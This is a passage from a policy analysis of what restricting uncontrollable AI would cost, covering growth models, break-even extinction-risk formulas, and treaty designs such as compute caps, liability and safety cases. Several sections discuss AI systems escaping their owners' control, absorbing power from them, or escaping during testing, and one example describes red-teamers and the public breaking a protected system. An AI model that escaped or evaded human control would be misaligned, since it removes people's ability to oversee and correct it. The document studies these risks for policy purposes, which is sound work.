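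They also find that explosive growth might not require new ideas. They estimate the computing cost of an AI system equivalent to one worker at about $15,000. At that price, an economy that invested 20% of its output could add AI workers fast enough to grow by 30% a year. This calculation depends on how much computing the human brain does, which is very uncertain. If the true figure were ten times higher, explosive growth would be unlikely at the hardware prices they used. The estimate also leaves out the cost of robots for physical work.

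Erdil and Besiroglu's last argument is that AI could cause a one-off jump in output. In a simple model where AI makes 90% of tasks almost free, people can concentrate on the remaining 10%, and output can rise a hundredfold. They consider this their weakest argument. It assumes practically unlimited AI labour, but they estimate that all the world's computing hardware at the time of writing could have run at most 100 million simulated workers. The jump could also take so long that growth never became explosive.

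They consider nine objections, the most serious of which include regulation, shortages of land and energy, and slow automation. Another is that people may prefer goods and services provided by other people. They judge that none of these rules out explosive growth, and give about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century.

Much of the disagreement is about bottlenecks. If AI does every office task instantly but laboratory experiments and construction take as long as before, those slow steps limit growth. Korinek and colleagues find that AI-assisted research adds only 0.6% to the stock of ideas by 2030, even in their extreme scenario, because physical tasks hold research back. Erdil and Besiroglu's larger effects occur only if AI replaces people in nearly all work, or if there is enough computing power to make up for the tasks AI can't do.

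Not all economists expect small effects. In a survey described in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, economists gave a 47% chance to moderate AI progress by 2030 and a 14% chance to exceptionally rapid progress, which they expected could bring major increases in growth and inequality.

### An estimate of what restrictions would cost

Few studies directly estimate what society would lose by restricting AI. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares two imagined economies from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI helps workers and researchers but can't replace them. In "Agent World", AI agents can work and do research independently, and firms can create more of them by buying computing hardware.

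Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations with different assumptions. Annual growth averaged 1.8% without AI, 2.0% in Tool World and 5.8% in Agent World. The small gain in Tool World is close to Acemoglu's estimate. Agent World grew faster than Tool World by an average of 3.8 percentage points, with a median of 2.6. In about 2% of simulations, Tool World grew slightly faster.

By 2045, Agent World's economy was on average 3.6 times as large as Tool World's, but a few simulations with explosive growth pull that average up. The median gap in annual growth, 2.6 points, makes the economy only about 1.7 times as large after 20 years. The result depends most on the assumption about how many agents a given amount of computing can support, which Sytsma varies by a factor of 1,000 because there is no direct evidence for it.

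He then asks how valuable Tool World's other advantages, such as safety, would have to be to justify giving up Agent World. The answer ranges from 1.2 times the economy's 2025 output, for a planner who strongly dislikes risk, to 2.8 times for one who minds it much less. For the United States, the lower figure is about $32 trillion. These estimates only cover the years to 2045. If the growth gap continued afterwards, the range would be 2.4 to 7.7 times 2025 output.

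Sytsma presents Agent World as an upper bound on the economic gain. He assumes that agents are safe, that they can fully replace human workers, and that the economy adjusts without unemployment or political conflict. He therefore estimates what autonomous agents would be worth if people already knew how to control them.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a five-year agreement to limit the computing power used to train AI, and cites Sytsma's work for the short-term benefits that such an agreement might forgo. Developers could still improve their systems through better data and algorithms, so the loss would be smaller than under a complete halt. Members would use the five years to agree on conditions for relaxing the limit, which makes the agreement a delay rather than a permanent ban.

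### Delay or permanent loss: an illustrative calculation

A hypothetical example shows how much that difference matters. Suppose world output is $120 trillion a year, slightly above the $111.3 trillion that *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) gives as the World Bank's figure for 2025. Suppose also that capability gains would make output permanently 7% higher than it would otherwise have been. This is a *level effect*, because output rises once and then grows at its old rate.

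The gain is worth $8.4 trillion a year, so a five-year delay costs 5 × $8.4 trillion, or $42 trillion, without discounting. After five years, the world gets the full 7% gain and loses nothing more. In practice the gain would arrive gradually as firms adopted the new systems, so people would feel the loss later, but the undiscounted total would still be $42 trillion.

A permanent ban loses the gain in every future year, and the total loss is finite only if later years count for less. Economists use a discount rate to convert future money into its value today. The lost 7% grows with the economy, so the total depends on how far the discount rate exceeds economic growth. If the difference is three percentage points, the permanent loss is $8.4 trillion ÷ 0.03, or **$280 trillion**. With the same discounting, the five-year delay costs about $39 trillion, or 14% as much.

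The permanent loss is also much more sensitive to the discount rate: with a difference of one point instead of three, the permanent loss triples to $840 trillion, while the cost of the delay rises only to about $41 trillion. Someone who quotes an enormous figure for the cost of restricting AI may be assuming a permanent ban and a low discount rate, although the proposal is for a delay of a few years.

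A *growth effect* changes the result much more. Suppose AI adds one percentage point to annual growth forever instead of raising output once by 7%. A five-year delay then means missing five years of extra growth, which leaves output permanently about 5% below the path it would otherwise have followed.

| Assumed effect of AI | Five-year delay | Permanent ban |
|---|---|---|
| Output 7% higher | $39 trillion | $280 trillion |
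| Growth one point higher forever | $280 trillion | $2,000 trillion |

*Both rows use a discount rate three points above growth without AI.*

If AI added three or more percentage points to annual growth forever, the cost of a permanent ban would be infinite at this discount rate. Sytsma's average gap of 3.8 points is above that threshold, so the estimated cost depends heavily on the chosen end date. Coefficient Giving's *What Is Progress Worth?* (2026), a calculator that converts changes in growth into an equivalent amount of cash today, covers 300 years. Over that period, an extra 0.1 points of annual growth makes an economy about 35% larger. Nobody can forecast growth that far ahead, so the largest estimates mostly reflect the assumption that the effect never fades.

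Sytsma estimates that making self-replicating agents possible one year earlier is worth about 60% of a year's GDP in his median simulation, with a range from 20% to 380%. This is probably too high, because he counts the whole increase in output each year, including growth that would have happened without AI. At an ordinary rate of 2%, that growth accounts for about 20% of a year's GDP. The remainder is still several times the 7% that a one-year delay costs in the example with a level effect.

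None of these sums includes catastrophic risk. In the calculations of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), that risk can outweigh even growth of 30% a year.

### Who gains and who loses

Chip makers have already received a large share of the money. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, took in $96.2 billion in the quarter to July 2026, including $89 billion from data centres (Fortune, 2026, *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates*). Its customers pay for the chips whether or not their AI products make a profit. Much of Nvidia's future revenue depends on companies building ever larger systems, so it would have a strong reason to oppose a halt.

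CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, says developers hope to earn money from businesses, consumers and governments, or indirectly by using AI themselves. Competition limits how much of the benefit they can keep. Finke puts American systems about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If every developer had to stop at the same level, those behind would catch up and the leaders could no longer charge extra for having the best system, so users would probably pay less.

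Higher productivity normally reaches the public through lower prices, higher wages and more leisure, as Sytsma explains in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth* (2025). But Korinek and colleagues find that the gains could be very unequal. The table compares their scenarios for 2030 with an economy without AI. "Cognitive workers" are people in management, professional, sales and office jobs.

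| Measure in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Income from capital | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Income from labour | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total pay of cognitive workers | −0.3% | −4.6% | −31.0% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers (2.9% without AI) | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

In the extreme scenario, almost the entire increase in GDP goes to owners of capital. Wages in non-cognitive occupations, such as construction and electrical work, rise by about a third, but cognitive workers lose about as much in total as other workers gain. A transfer worth 9% of GDP could restore cognitive workers' income. Korinek and colleagues know of no precedent for transfers on that scale in response to new technology.

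Even a moderate gain could leave many people worse off. In one variation, firms can't expand their capital easily, AI replaces more workers than it assists, and displaced workers struggle to find new jobs. GDP rises by 7.2%, but total labour income falls by 4.3% of what GDP would have been without AI. Compensating cognitive workers would take 84% of the economic gain. By renouncing advanced AI, a government could give up a large increase in GDP that most of its voters would never have received.

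Governments would collect some of the gain through taxes, but many depend heavily on taxing wages. If income moved from workers to owners of capital, tax revenue might grow more slowly than the economy while unemployment benefits cost more. Countries without major AI companies would have even less to tax, though their citizens and firms could still buy cheaper AI services. Sytsma models a single economy, so he can't estimate whether such countries would catch up by importing AI or fall further behind.

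The likely losers from advanced AI far outnumber the companies that sell it, and office workers who fear for their jobs might support restrictions. But many people don't know whether they would gain or lose. Chip makers and developers can already see their gains in orders and customers, and they are less scattered than the beneficiaries of nuclear power.

Those companies may also demand compensation, as the owners of Germany's reactors did. A halt would not make their data centres worthless, because they could still run existing systems. But the companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year in the expectation of better systems, and Germany's payment of €2.4 billion is very small by comparison.

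## Is there anything to lose by not building a system nobody can control?

Several opponents of superintelligence deny that the largest losses cited in the economic argument are real. They argue that a system that escapes its owner earns the owner nothing, so a company or state that declines to build one gives up nothing.

In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, calls the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) a "suicide race". AGI means AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as a human. The winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser, but Tegmark argues that both sides lose massively if either one builds AGI, because he expects developers to build it before anyone knows how to control it. According to Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt 'suicide race' of AGI*, he said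 on stage that whoever gets AGI first will lose control of it and ruin things for everyone.

His colleague Anthony Aguirre argues that as AI becomes more autonomous, it will take power from its owners instead of giving it to them. He concludes that a race to superintelligence is "ultimately self-defeating" (quoted in Clark, 2025, *Import AI 435*). In the summary of his paper, *Why the superintelligent AI agents we are racing to create would absorb power*, control means that people can understand the system, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down. Aguirre thinks such control is essentially unattainable for superintelligence, partly because its overseers would be competing with something faster and more strategic than they are.

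Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that building superintelligence would kill everyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who disagrees with them, writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that they regard superintelligence as almost certain doom and want a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it and research into better algorithms.

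If everyone knew that a particular system would escape and destroy its owner, the argument would be valid. Under the accounting rule, renouncing the system would give up no economic benefit and remove an enormous risk. Even a company that cared only about profit would decline to build it. However, a system might earn money for a while before anyone lost control of it, and its owner would be giving up that income. Tegmark also mentions a small school of thinkers, including the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who would welcome smarter machines as humanity's successors and so wouldn't count losing control as a loss.

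Tegmark adds that the world can get nearly everything it wants from "tool AI", his term for controllable AI that helps people with specific goals. He cites medical research, safer driving and cleaner energy. This claim is harder to defend, because in Sytsma's simulations most of the extra growth came from agents that could replace workers, and very little from tools that assisted them. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2023) defines AGI as a combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, and says this combination is what would let machines replace people wholesale. The features that make such a system hard to control are therefore largely the ones that would make it valuable if it could be controlled.

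### Deciding before anyone knows

A government or company has to decide whether to go ahead with a system before it knows whether control will work. Suppose engineers believe that a proposed system has an 80% chance of staying under control and doubling everyone's consumption, and a 20% chance of killing everyone. A ban prevents both outcomes. In hindsight, it would have forgone the doubling only if control would have worked. At the time of the decision, the opportunity cost is the doubling weighted by its 80% chance.

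A ban on every system that nobody has yet shown to be controllable would also stop some that would have behaved well, through good engineering or luck, and the no-value argument leaves out what those systems would have been worth. Tegmark's case rests on his estimate that developers are highly unlikely to solve control in time. Someone who accepts the rest of his reasoning but puts the risk of failure at 5% could reach the opposite conclusion.

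### The break-even risk

How high must the risk be for building the system to be worse than never building it? Suppose the system kills everyone with probability *p* and otherwise multiplies everyone's consumption by *m*. Let *v* be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For an American who consumes $40,000 a year and values a year of life at $200,000, *v* is 5.

Economists use *utility* to measure how much good consumption does for a person. Under logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount. If death counts as zero and today's consumption as 1, a year of life today is worth *v*, and a year after a successful launch is worth *v* + ln *m*. Building is better than never building when

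(1 − *p*)(*v* + ln *m*) > *v*,

which rearranges to

***p* < ln *m* / (*v* + ln *m*).**

Many economists think the value of extra money falls faster as people get richer than logarithmic utility implies. With a *risk aversion* of 2, a common alternative, a successful launch adds 1 − 1/*m* to utility instead of ln *m*, so 1 − 1/*m* replaces ln *m* in both places in the formula. The table gives the highest acceptable risk when *v* is 5.

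| Consumption multiplied by | Logarithmic utility | Risk aversion of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.07 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 12% | 9% |
| 10 | 32% | 15% |
| 100 | 48% | 17% |
| Infinity | 100% | 17% |

Greater wealth matters less in the right-hand column because utility there has a ceiling. Doubling consumption provides half of all the extra utility that money could bring, and a tenfold rise provides 90%. A catastrophe still takes away everything, so going from ten times richer to infinitely rich barely changes how much risk is worth taking. Under logarithmic utility, which has no ceiling, a large enough fortune can justify almost any gamble.

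The first row uses the 7% gain from the illustrative calculation in the previous section. People who expect AI to add only a few per cent to output have the least reason to accept any risk of catastrophe, although many of them think the risk is tiny.

These thresholds assume that everyone gains equally, that the gain arrives at once, and that people would otherwise stay as well off as they are now. They also exclude people not yet born.

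### Jones's two models

The break-even formula simplifies work by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones asks how long a society should run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but might kill everyone. He values a year of life at six times annual consumption, based on American figures of about $250,000 and $40,000 respectively.

In his first model, the society should keep using the AI as long as the annual risk multiplied by the value of life is less than annual growth. If the risk is 1%, growth is 10%, and a year of life is worth six years of consumption, the product is 6%, so the AI is worth using. But people have more to lose as they get richer. Once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, the product reaches 10% and they should stop.

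How long the society should run the AI depends on its utility function. With logarithmic utility, the value of life rises so slowly that the society should run the AI for 40 years, by which time consumption has grown 55-fold and the cumulative chance of extinction is one in three. With a risk aversion of 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a cumulative risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the society should never start, even with logarithmic utility. Jones describes both risk figures as "completely made up", so the useful result is how much the answer changes with the assumptions.

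His second model replaces the annual risk with a single gamble. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, either growth rises to 10% or consumption becomes infinite at once. AI may also halve the death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table gives the highest one-off risk of extinction worth taking.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
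|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

The 7.1% is half of what the break-even formula would give for a *v* of 6. It is lower because ordinary growth would have made people richer anyway, so they gain less from the gamble. Jones finds the near-logarithmic results unappealing, and most of the economics he draws on assumes greater risk aversion. If he is right, no amount of money alone justifies a risk of more than a few per cent.

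Longer lives change the result because, in this model, an extra year of life doesn't lose value the way an extra dollar does. The effect is stronger for someone who gives the distant future more weight. In one such case, with infinite consumption and a risk aversion of 2, the acceptable risk falls to 3% if AI doesn't reduce deaths and rises to 91% if it does. Part of that increase comes from Jones's assumption that the birth rate stays the same, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example without that assumption, doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of up to 50%.

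Jones acknowledges that he treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Each individual has the same chance of dying in both cases, but many people think extinction is much worse and would want lower thresholds.

### Bostrom's surgery analogy

Bostrom builds his case almost entirely on longer lives. He considers only people who are alive today, and compares them to a patient with severe heart disease who might die in surgery but will die of the disease without it.

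He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live, and that a successful superintelligence would develop medicine that kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would then increase average life expectancy if (1 − *p*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true when *p* is below about 97%. If the medicine added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%.

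Most of the 97% therefore comes from assuming that superintelligence can end ageing, which no existing medicine comes close to doing. The calculation also treats 1,400 years of life as exactly 35 times as good as 40. Bostrom recognises that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, and he allows for this in later versions of the model. He also accepts that if an effective anti-ageing treatment came from another source, it could be best to wait considerably longer. Controllable AI might help to find such a treatment, in which case a partial renunciation would give up much less than his simple comparison suggests.

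*Optimal timing for superintelligence* has drawn strong criticism. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the accelerationism he finds in it abhorrent. A critic on LessWrong expected people to quote the paper in favour of going faster, even though its calculation assumes away nearly all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom appears to have replied that he would not endorse this viewpoint all things considered, but that it might be one component of a better one. People who care about future generations have a further reason to reject the 97%, since extinction would prevent them from ever existing.

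### Now or later

Few people on either side want to give up superintelligence forever, so the realistic alternative to building it now is often to build it later, with better control. Tegmark would treat AGI like a drug that regulators haven't yet approved, and thinks it would be worth waiting another couple of decades for a beneficial version. Even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, according to Bostrom, although their proposed treaty has no end date.

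This greatly reduces the loss from caution. Suppose AI doubles consumption, utility is logarithmic, and the future is discounted at 2% a year, the effective rate in Jones's baseline. A 10% risk is below the 12% threshold, so building now is better than never building, but only slightly, and little is lost by postponing it. Waiting five years is better than building now if the extra safety work reduces the risk from 10% to less than 9.8%. If AI multiplied consumption by ten, the risk would have to fall below 7.7%.

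Jones leaves delay out of his models, but he notes that it may be best to wait until the risk is as low as it can get and only then apply calculations like his. Houlden's 2024 extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds the option to pause. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code behind his results, and in the corrected version, pausing is best in some cases.

Waiting does more harm if superintelligence would save lives. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. A five-year delay could therefore lead to as many as 310 million avoidable deaths, but only if a superintelligence would have prevented every death from its first day. New treatments take time to test and distribute, so the true figure would be lower. But each percentage point of extinction risk means about 82 million expected deaths in a world of 8.2 billion people. Counting only people alive today, a year's delay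 is worthwhile if it reduces that risk by about three-quarters of a percentage point.

Bostrom calculates how long people should wait, given the initial risk and how quickly safety research reduces it. The table shows some of his results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, without discounting.

| Annual reduction in the risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
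|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of its current level | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years |
| 10% of its current level | Launch now | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% of its current level | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The best wait before launch is short when safety research is fast, because the risk soon falls, and also when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. A 3% discount rate makes the best wait longer. At that rate, if the initial risk is 50% and safety research makes no progress, the best choice is never to launch.

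One of his assumptions makes waiting look worse than it is. He assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, because a constant death rate of 2.5% gives people an average of 40 more years. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of the world's population a year. In his model, people should wait as long as a year of safety research lowers the risk by enough to outweigh that year's ordinary deaths. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, they should launch once it has fallen to about 19%. With a death rate of 0.8%, they should wait until it is about 6%. Starting from 20%, that takes nearly 11 years instead of eight months. The correct wait would be somewhat shorter, because today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages, but it would still be years.

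Bostrom expects safety to improve fastest in the first months after AGI becomes possible, because researchers can learn more from a finished system than from its predecessors. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely. This plan assumes that developers can safely keep and study a system before they know how to control it. If the system can escape during testing, much of the danger comes before the pause.

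He also lists ways a pause could backfire. Work might move to less careful developers or secret military programmes. Better chips and algorithms could accumulate during the pause and cause a sudden leap when it ended, and a temporary pause might become permanent. He therefore declines to base a policy recommendation on his models.

### Who bears the risk?

The calculations so far assume that the person taking the gamble has as much to gain as everyone else, but the founder of a successful AI company could gain far more. Suppose that AI would multiply a founder's consumption by 1,000 but raise the average person's by only 7%. With a risk aversion of 2 and a *v* of 5, the founder should accept a risk of up to 17%, and the average person only 1.3%. With logarithmic utility, the founder's threshold rises to 58%. These thresholds assume that the founder values life as much as anyone else but ignores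 what happens to other people.

A company can be more reckless still, because it has no life to lose and its shareholders can lose only what they have invested. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company is worth $1 trillion and a successful superintelligence would add $2 trillion. If its directors consider only the share price, they should go ahead at any risk below two-thirds. The deaths of people outside the company don't enter into the calculation, and no court would be left to award damages. In practice, the directors' own wish to live should make them more careful than this.

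Members of the public differ in similar ways. Bostrom points out that people who are old, seriously ill or very poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. An elderly leader might reasonably accept a risk that would be unreasonable for a healthy 20-year-old. A head of government may also care more about national power or a place in history than about consumption.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a 2021 analysis by Binder, also compares private and social risk. Binder was surprised by how easily accepting a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity as a whole. Selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk. He concludes, uncomfortably, that spreading safety techniques might not always reduce the danger, because someone who would otherwise have waited might launch a safer system.

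Self-interest alone may not stop people from building uncontrollable systems. It would if disaster were nearly certain, but at a risk of 10% or 15%, a founder or a company could expect to profit from a gamble that is bad for almost everyone else. A government that wanted to protect the public would then have to forbid them from building the system, even if no rival existed.

### How likely is a catastrophe?

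Estimates of *p* differ by far more than the thresholds do. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024), the largest survey of researchers, questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. When the question specified that the cause would be people's inability to control AI, the median was 10%. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. The higher answer suggests that many respondents had no firm estimate. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance.

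Forecasters with good records on other subjects are much less worried. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median "superforecaster" put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI specialist at 3%. Yudkowsky and Soares think disaster is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going very badly, a broader category than extinction.

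The *p* in the break-even formula is the chance of disaster if someone built superintelligence now, and none of these figures measures exactly that. The survey and tournament estimates cover the future as a whole, including the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence or that researchers learn to control it first, so *p* could be much higher than either suggests. Both also predate the most capable current systems, and there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate a rate.

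People can therefore accept the same formula and still disagree. At a risk of 0.4%, even a 7% rise in consumption would justify building instead of never building. At 5%, a doubling would be enough but a 7% rise would not. At 10%, a doubling would justify building with logarithmic utility but not with a risk aversion of 2. At 25%, no rise in consumption would justify building with a risk aversion of 2. In all of these cases, building later might still be better than building now.

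Jones adds that the gain and the risk probably grow together, because an AI powerful enough to transform living standards is also the kind most likely to be dangerous. People who disagree about *p* may therefore be imagining different systems. If several companies can build one, the decision falls to whichever has the lowest estimate of the risk, which may be the company that made the biggest mistake.

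## Can uncontrollable systems be banned while useful AI continues?

A government that wanted to stop a reckless company from building an uncontrollable system would need a rule that inspectors could apply. Inspectors can't measure controllability directly, because it depends on how a system would behave in situations nobody has tried and on the skill of the people running it. Any rule therefore has to rely on a substitute measure, so it will allow some uncontrollable systems and ban some controllable ones.

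Most of the economic cost comes from mistakenly banning controllable systems. If a rule banned only uncontrollable systems, the economy would lose only what those systems might have earned before their owners lost control of them.

There are at least three proposals for what to restrict. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would limit the computation used in training. Aguirre would restrict systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. The Statement on Superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people signed in late 2025, would forbid superintelligence until scientists agree that developers can control it.

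| | Cap on computation | Limit on combined features | Proof of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it forbids | New training above a fixed size, and research that leads towards superintelligence | Capable, general and autonomous systems without guarantees of control | Superintelligence, until there is scientific agreement and public support |
| What remains | Existing models, smaller new ones and exempted uses | Systems that lack one of the features or come with guarantees | Everything short of superintelligence |
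| Who checks | American and Chinese inspectors and a treaty body | Courts, regulators and auditors | Not specified |
| What it bans by mistake | Large but harmless models | Controllable agents whose developers can't prove it | Controllable systems that scientists still disagree about |
| What it misses | Dangerous models trained efficiently | Passive systems that users make autonomous | Systems with a convincing but wrong safety argument |

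### A cap on computation

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Their treaty measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a chip performs. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who can examine the code and data. The developer may use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission.

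Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could perform 10²² operations in roughly a week and 10²⁴ in about two years. The treaty therefore lets people keep up to 16 such chips without monitoring, and requires owners of larger clusters to move them to declared sites that inspectors can visit.

People could keep using existing models, including those above the cap, but could not train them much further. The treaty body could also exempt uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology. Even so, the cap is strict. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times the permitted computation, and by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the cap. A company could keep running DeepSeek-V3 but would need an exemption to train a similar model from scratch.

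Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what systems can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training. They set the cap low because they think setting it too high is much more dangerous than setting it too low. They also want governments to act before anyone has trained a dangerous system. Once one exists, inspectors would have to control how people run AI as well as how they train it, which would be more intrusive.

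As Finke points out, a cap on computation doesn't stop progress in data and algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If that continued for five years, a training run at the cap would achieve what today takes 243 times as much computation (3⁵). Progress might be slower under the treaty, since researchers could no longer test ideas at the largest scale. But a fixed cap would still allow more capable systems every year, which would preserve more of the economic benefit and provide less safety.

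Developers can also get better results from a finished model by letting it compute longer before it answers. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) gives this as one reason training computation can't be a permanent proxy for capability.

Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well. Their treaty would stop work on better methods for building general AI, and members would check compliance by gathering intelligence, interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work. They hope the restrictions would do little harm outside AI, but concede that those within AI might have to be fairly broad. The ban would also slow research that makes ordinary AI cheaper, so this version of partial renunciation would cost more than the cap alone.

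### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

Aguirre's rule depends on how capable, general and autonomous a system is. A program that plays Go brilliantly is capable but narrow. A self-driving car acts on its own but only drives. A chatbot may be capable and general but mostly just responds to questions. Aguirre considers such systems manageable, though he expects those with two of the three features to need a lot of care.

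He proposes a more flexible approach than simply banning the combination. Developers of systems with all three features would face *strict liability*, so they would have to pay for harm even if they had not been careless. Executives could sometimes face criminal charges, and judges could order a company to stop. A developer could avoid the harshest rules by showing that its system lacks one of the features or that people can reliably control it. Regulators would later add licences, with stricter requirements for more capable systems.

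Aguirre also wants a cap on computation, but only as a backstop against superintelligence. He sets it at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times higher than the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a model trained at the lower cap just over six years from now would match one trained at the higher cap today. Both proposals aim to prevent superintelligence, so the gap between them suggests that people know little about where the danger begins. Aguirre also proposes limiting how fast a system may compute while running, which partly addresses models that gain ability by computing for longer.

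In a footnote, he admits that the three features are hard to separate. Improving one tends to improve the others, and it may be hard to build a very capable general system that nobody can easily make autonomous. For example, a user could buy a permitted passive model and turn it into a restricted system by writing a few lines of code to connect it to software that carries out its recommendations.

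Liability works only if the developer can pay for the damage and someone is left to claim it. That makes it a weak deterrent against risking extinction, although the threat of prison might still make executives more careful. Aguirre himself says liability isn't ultimately the right way to prevent large-scale harm, but treats it as a measure governments could adopt quickly while they set up proper regulators.

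### Proving control first

The Statement on Superintelligence, as quoted by Scher and colleagues, would prohibit superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed "safely and controllably", along with strong public support. Because it applies only to superintelligence, it would leave the most room for other AI. But the quoted wording doesn't specify who decides whether scientists agree, or when a system becomes superintelligent.

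One way to put this idea into practice is to require a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. Aguirre would have AI developers write them and independent groups audit them. For the most capable systems, he wants developers to estimate the probability that control fails and justify the estimate. Mathematical proof would be the best justification, but programmers can so far prove safety properties only for fairly short programs.

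Timing is a serious problem for this approach. An aircraft maker can test a prototype before carrying passengers, but an AI developer seeking permission to train a system would have to make its case before the system exists. It could offer results from smaller systems or show that it can contain the new one, but the new system might behave differently.

A requirement to prove control also stops work when the evidence is unclear, which can be expensive. In an invented example, companies propose 100 systems, ten of which would be uncontrollable. Reviewers correctly reject nine of the ten, but they also reject 18 of the 90 controllable systems. Two-thirds of the systems they reject are controllable, and they still approve one uncontrollable system. Stricter reviewers might reject that one too, but they would probably also reject more controllable systems.

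In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) says that OpenAI wants to work with Congress on mandatory national safety regulation based on capability. Such regulation would not necessarily require developers to prove they can control a system before training it, so this is limited support for banning uncontrollable systems.

### When to relax the limit

A mistaken ban costs less if governments lift it once control improves. Finke reviewed the terms for ending eight sets of past agreements, including the NPT and the Montreal Protocol, and found that none defined what achievement would end the whole agreement. They mostly cover what happens when a member wants to leave. A limit on AI would need more than withdrawal terms, because its members would be giving up benefits they hoped to get later.

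He grades seven possible conditions for relaxing a cap on computation. His criteria include "accuracy", meaning how well a condition tracks the real danger, and "sovereignty", meaning how free members remain to change course.

| Condition for relaxing the cap | Accuracy | Easy to verify | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the cap is permanent | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
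| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be agreed later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

These grades are Finke's own judgements, but they show a conflict between choosing a condition that is easy to verify and choosing one that tracks safety. Everyone can tell when a date has passed, but that is no evidence that AI has become safe. Progress in safety research is a much better indicator, but members could argue about it for years. Companies with money at stake would also try to meet the wording of any condition without meeting its purpose.

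In one of his examples, testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that accepted the 3,000-hour test as proof would have relaxed its limit too early.

Finke's five-year agreement would set up an organisation to propose the conditions. If members couldn't agree on them by the deadline, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Any member could leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events. He chose four months because that is the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre, so members would have time to respond if an outsider began to catch up. But a member impatient for growth could refuse the extension, and the limit might then lapse before anyone had shown how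 to control the next systems.

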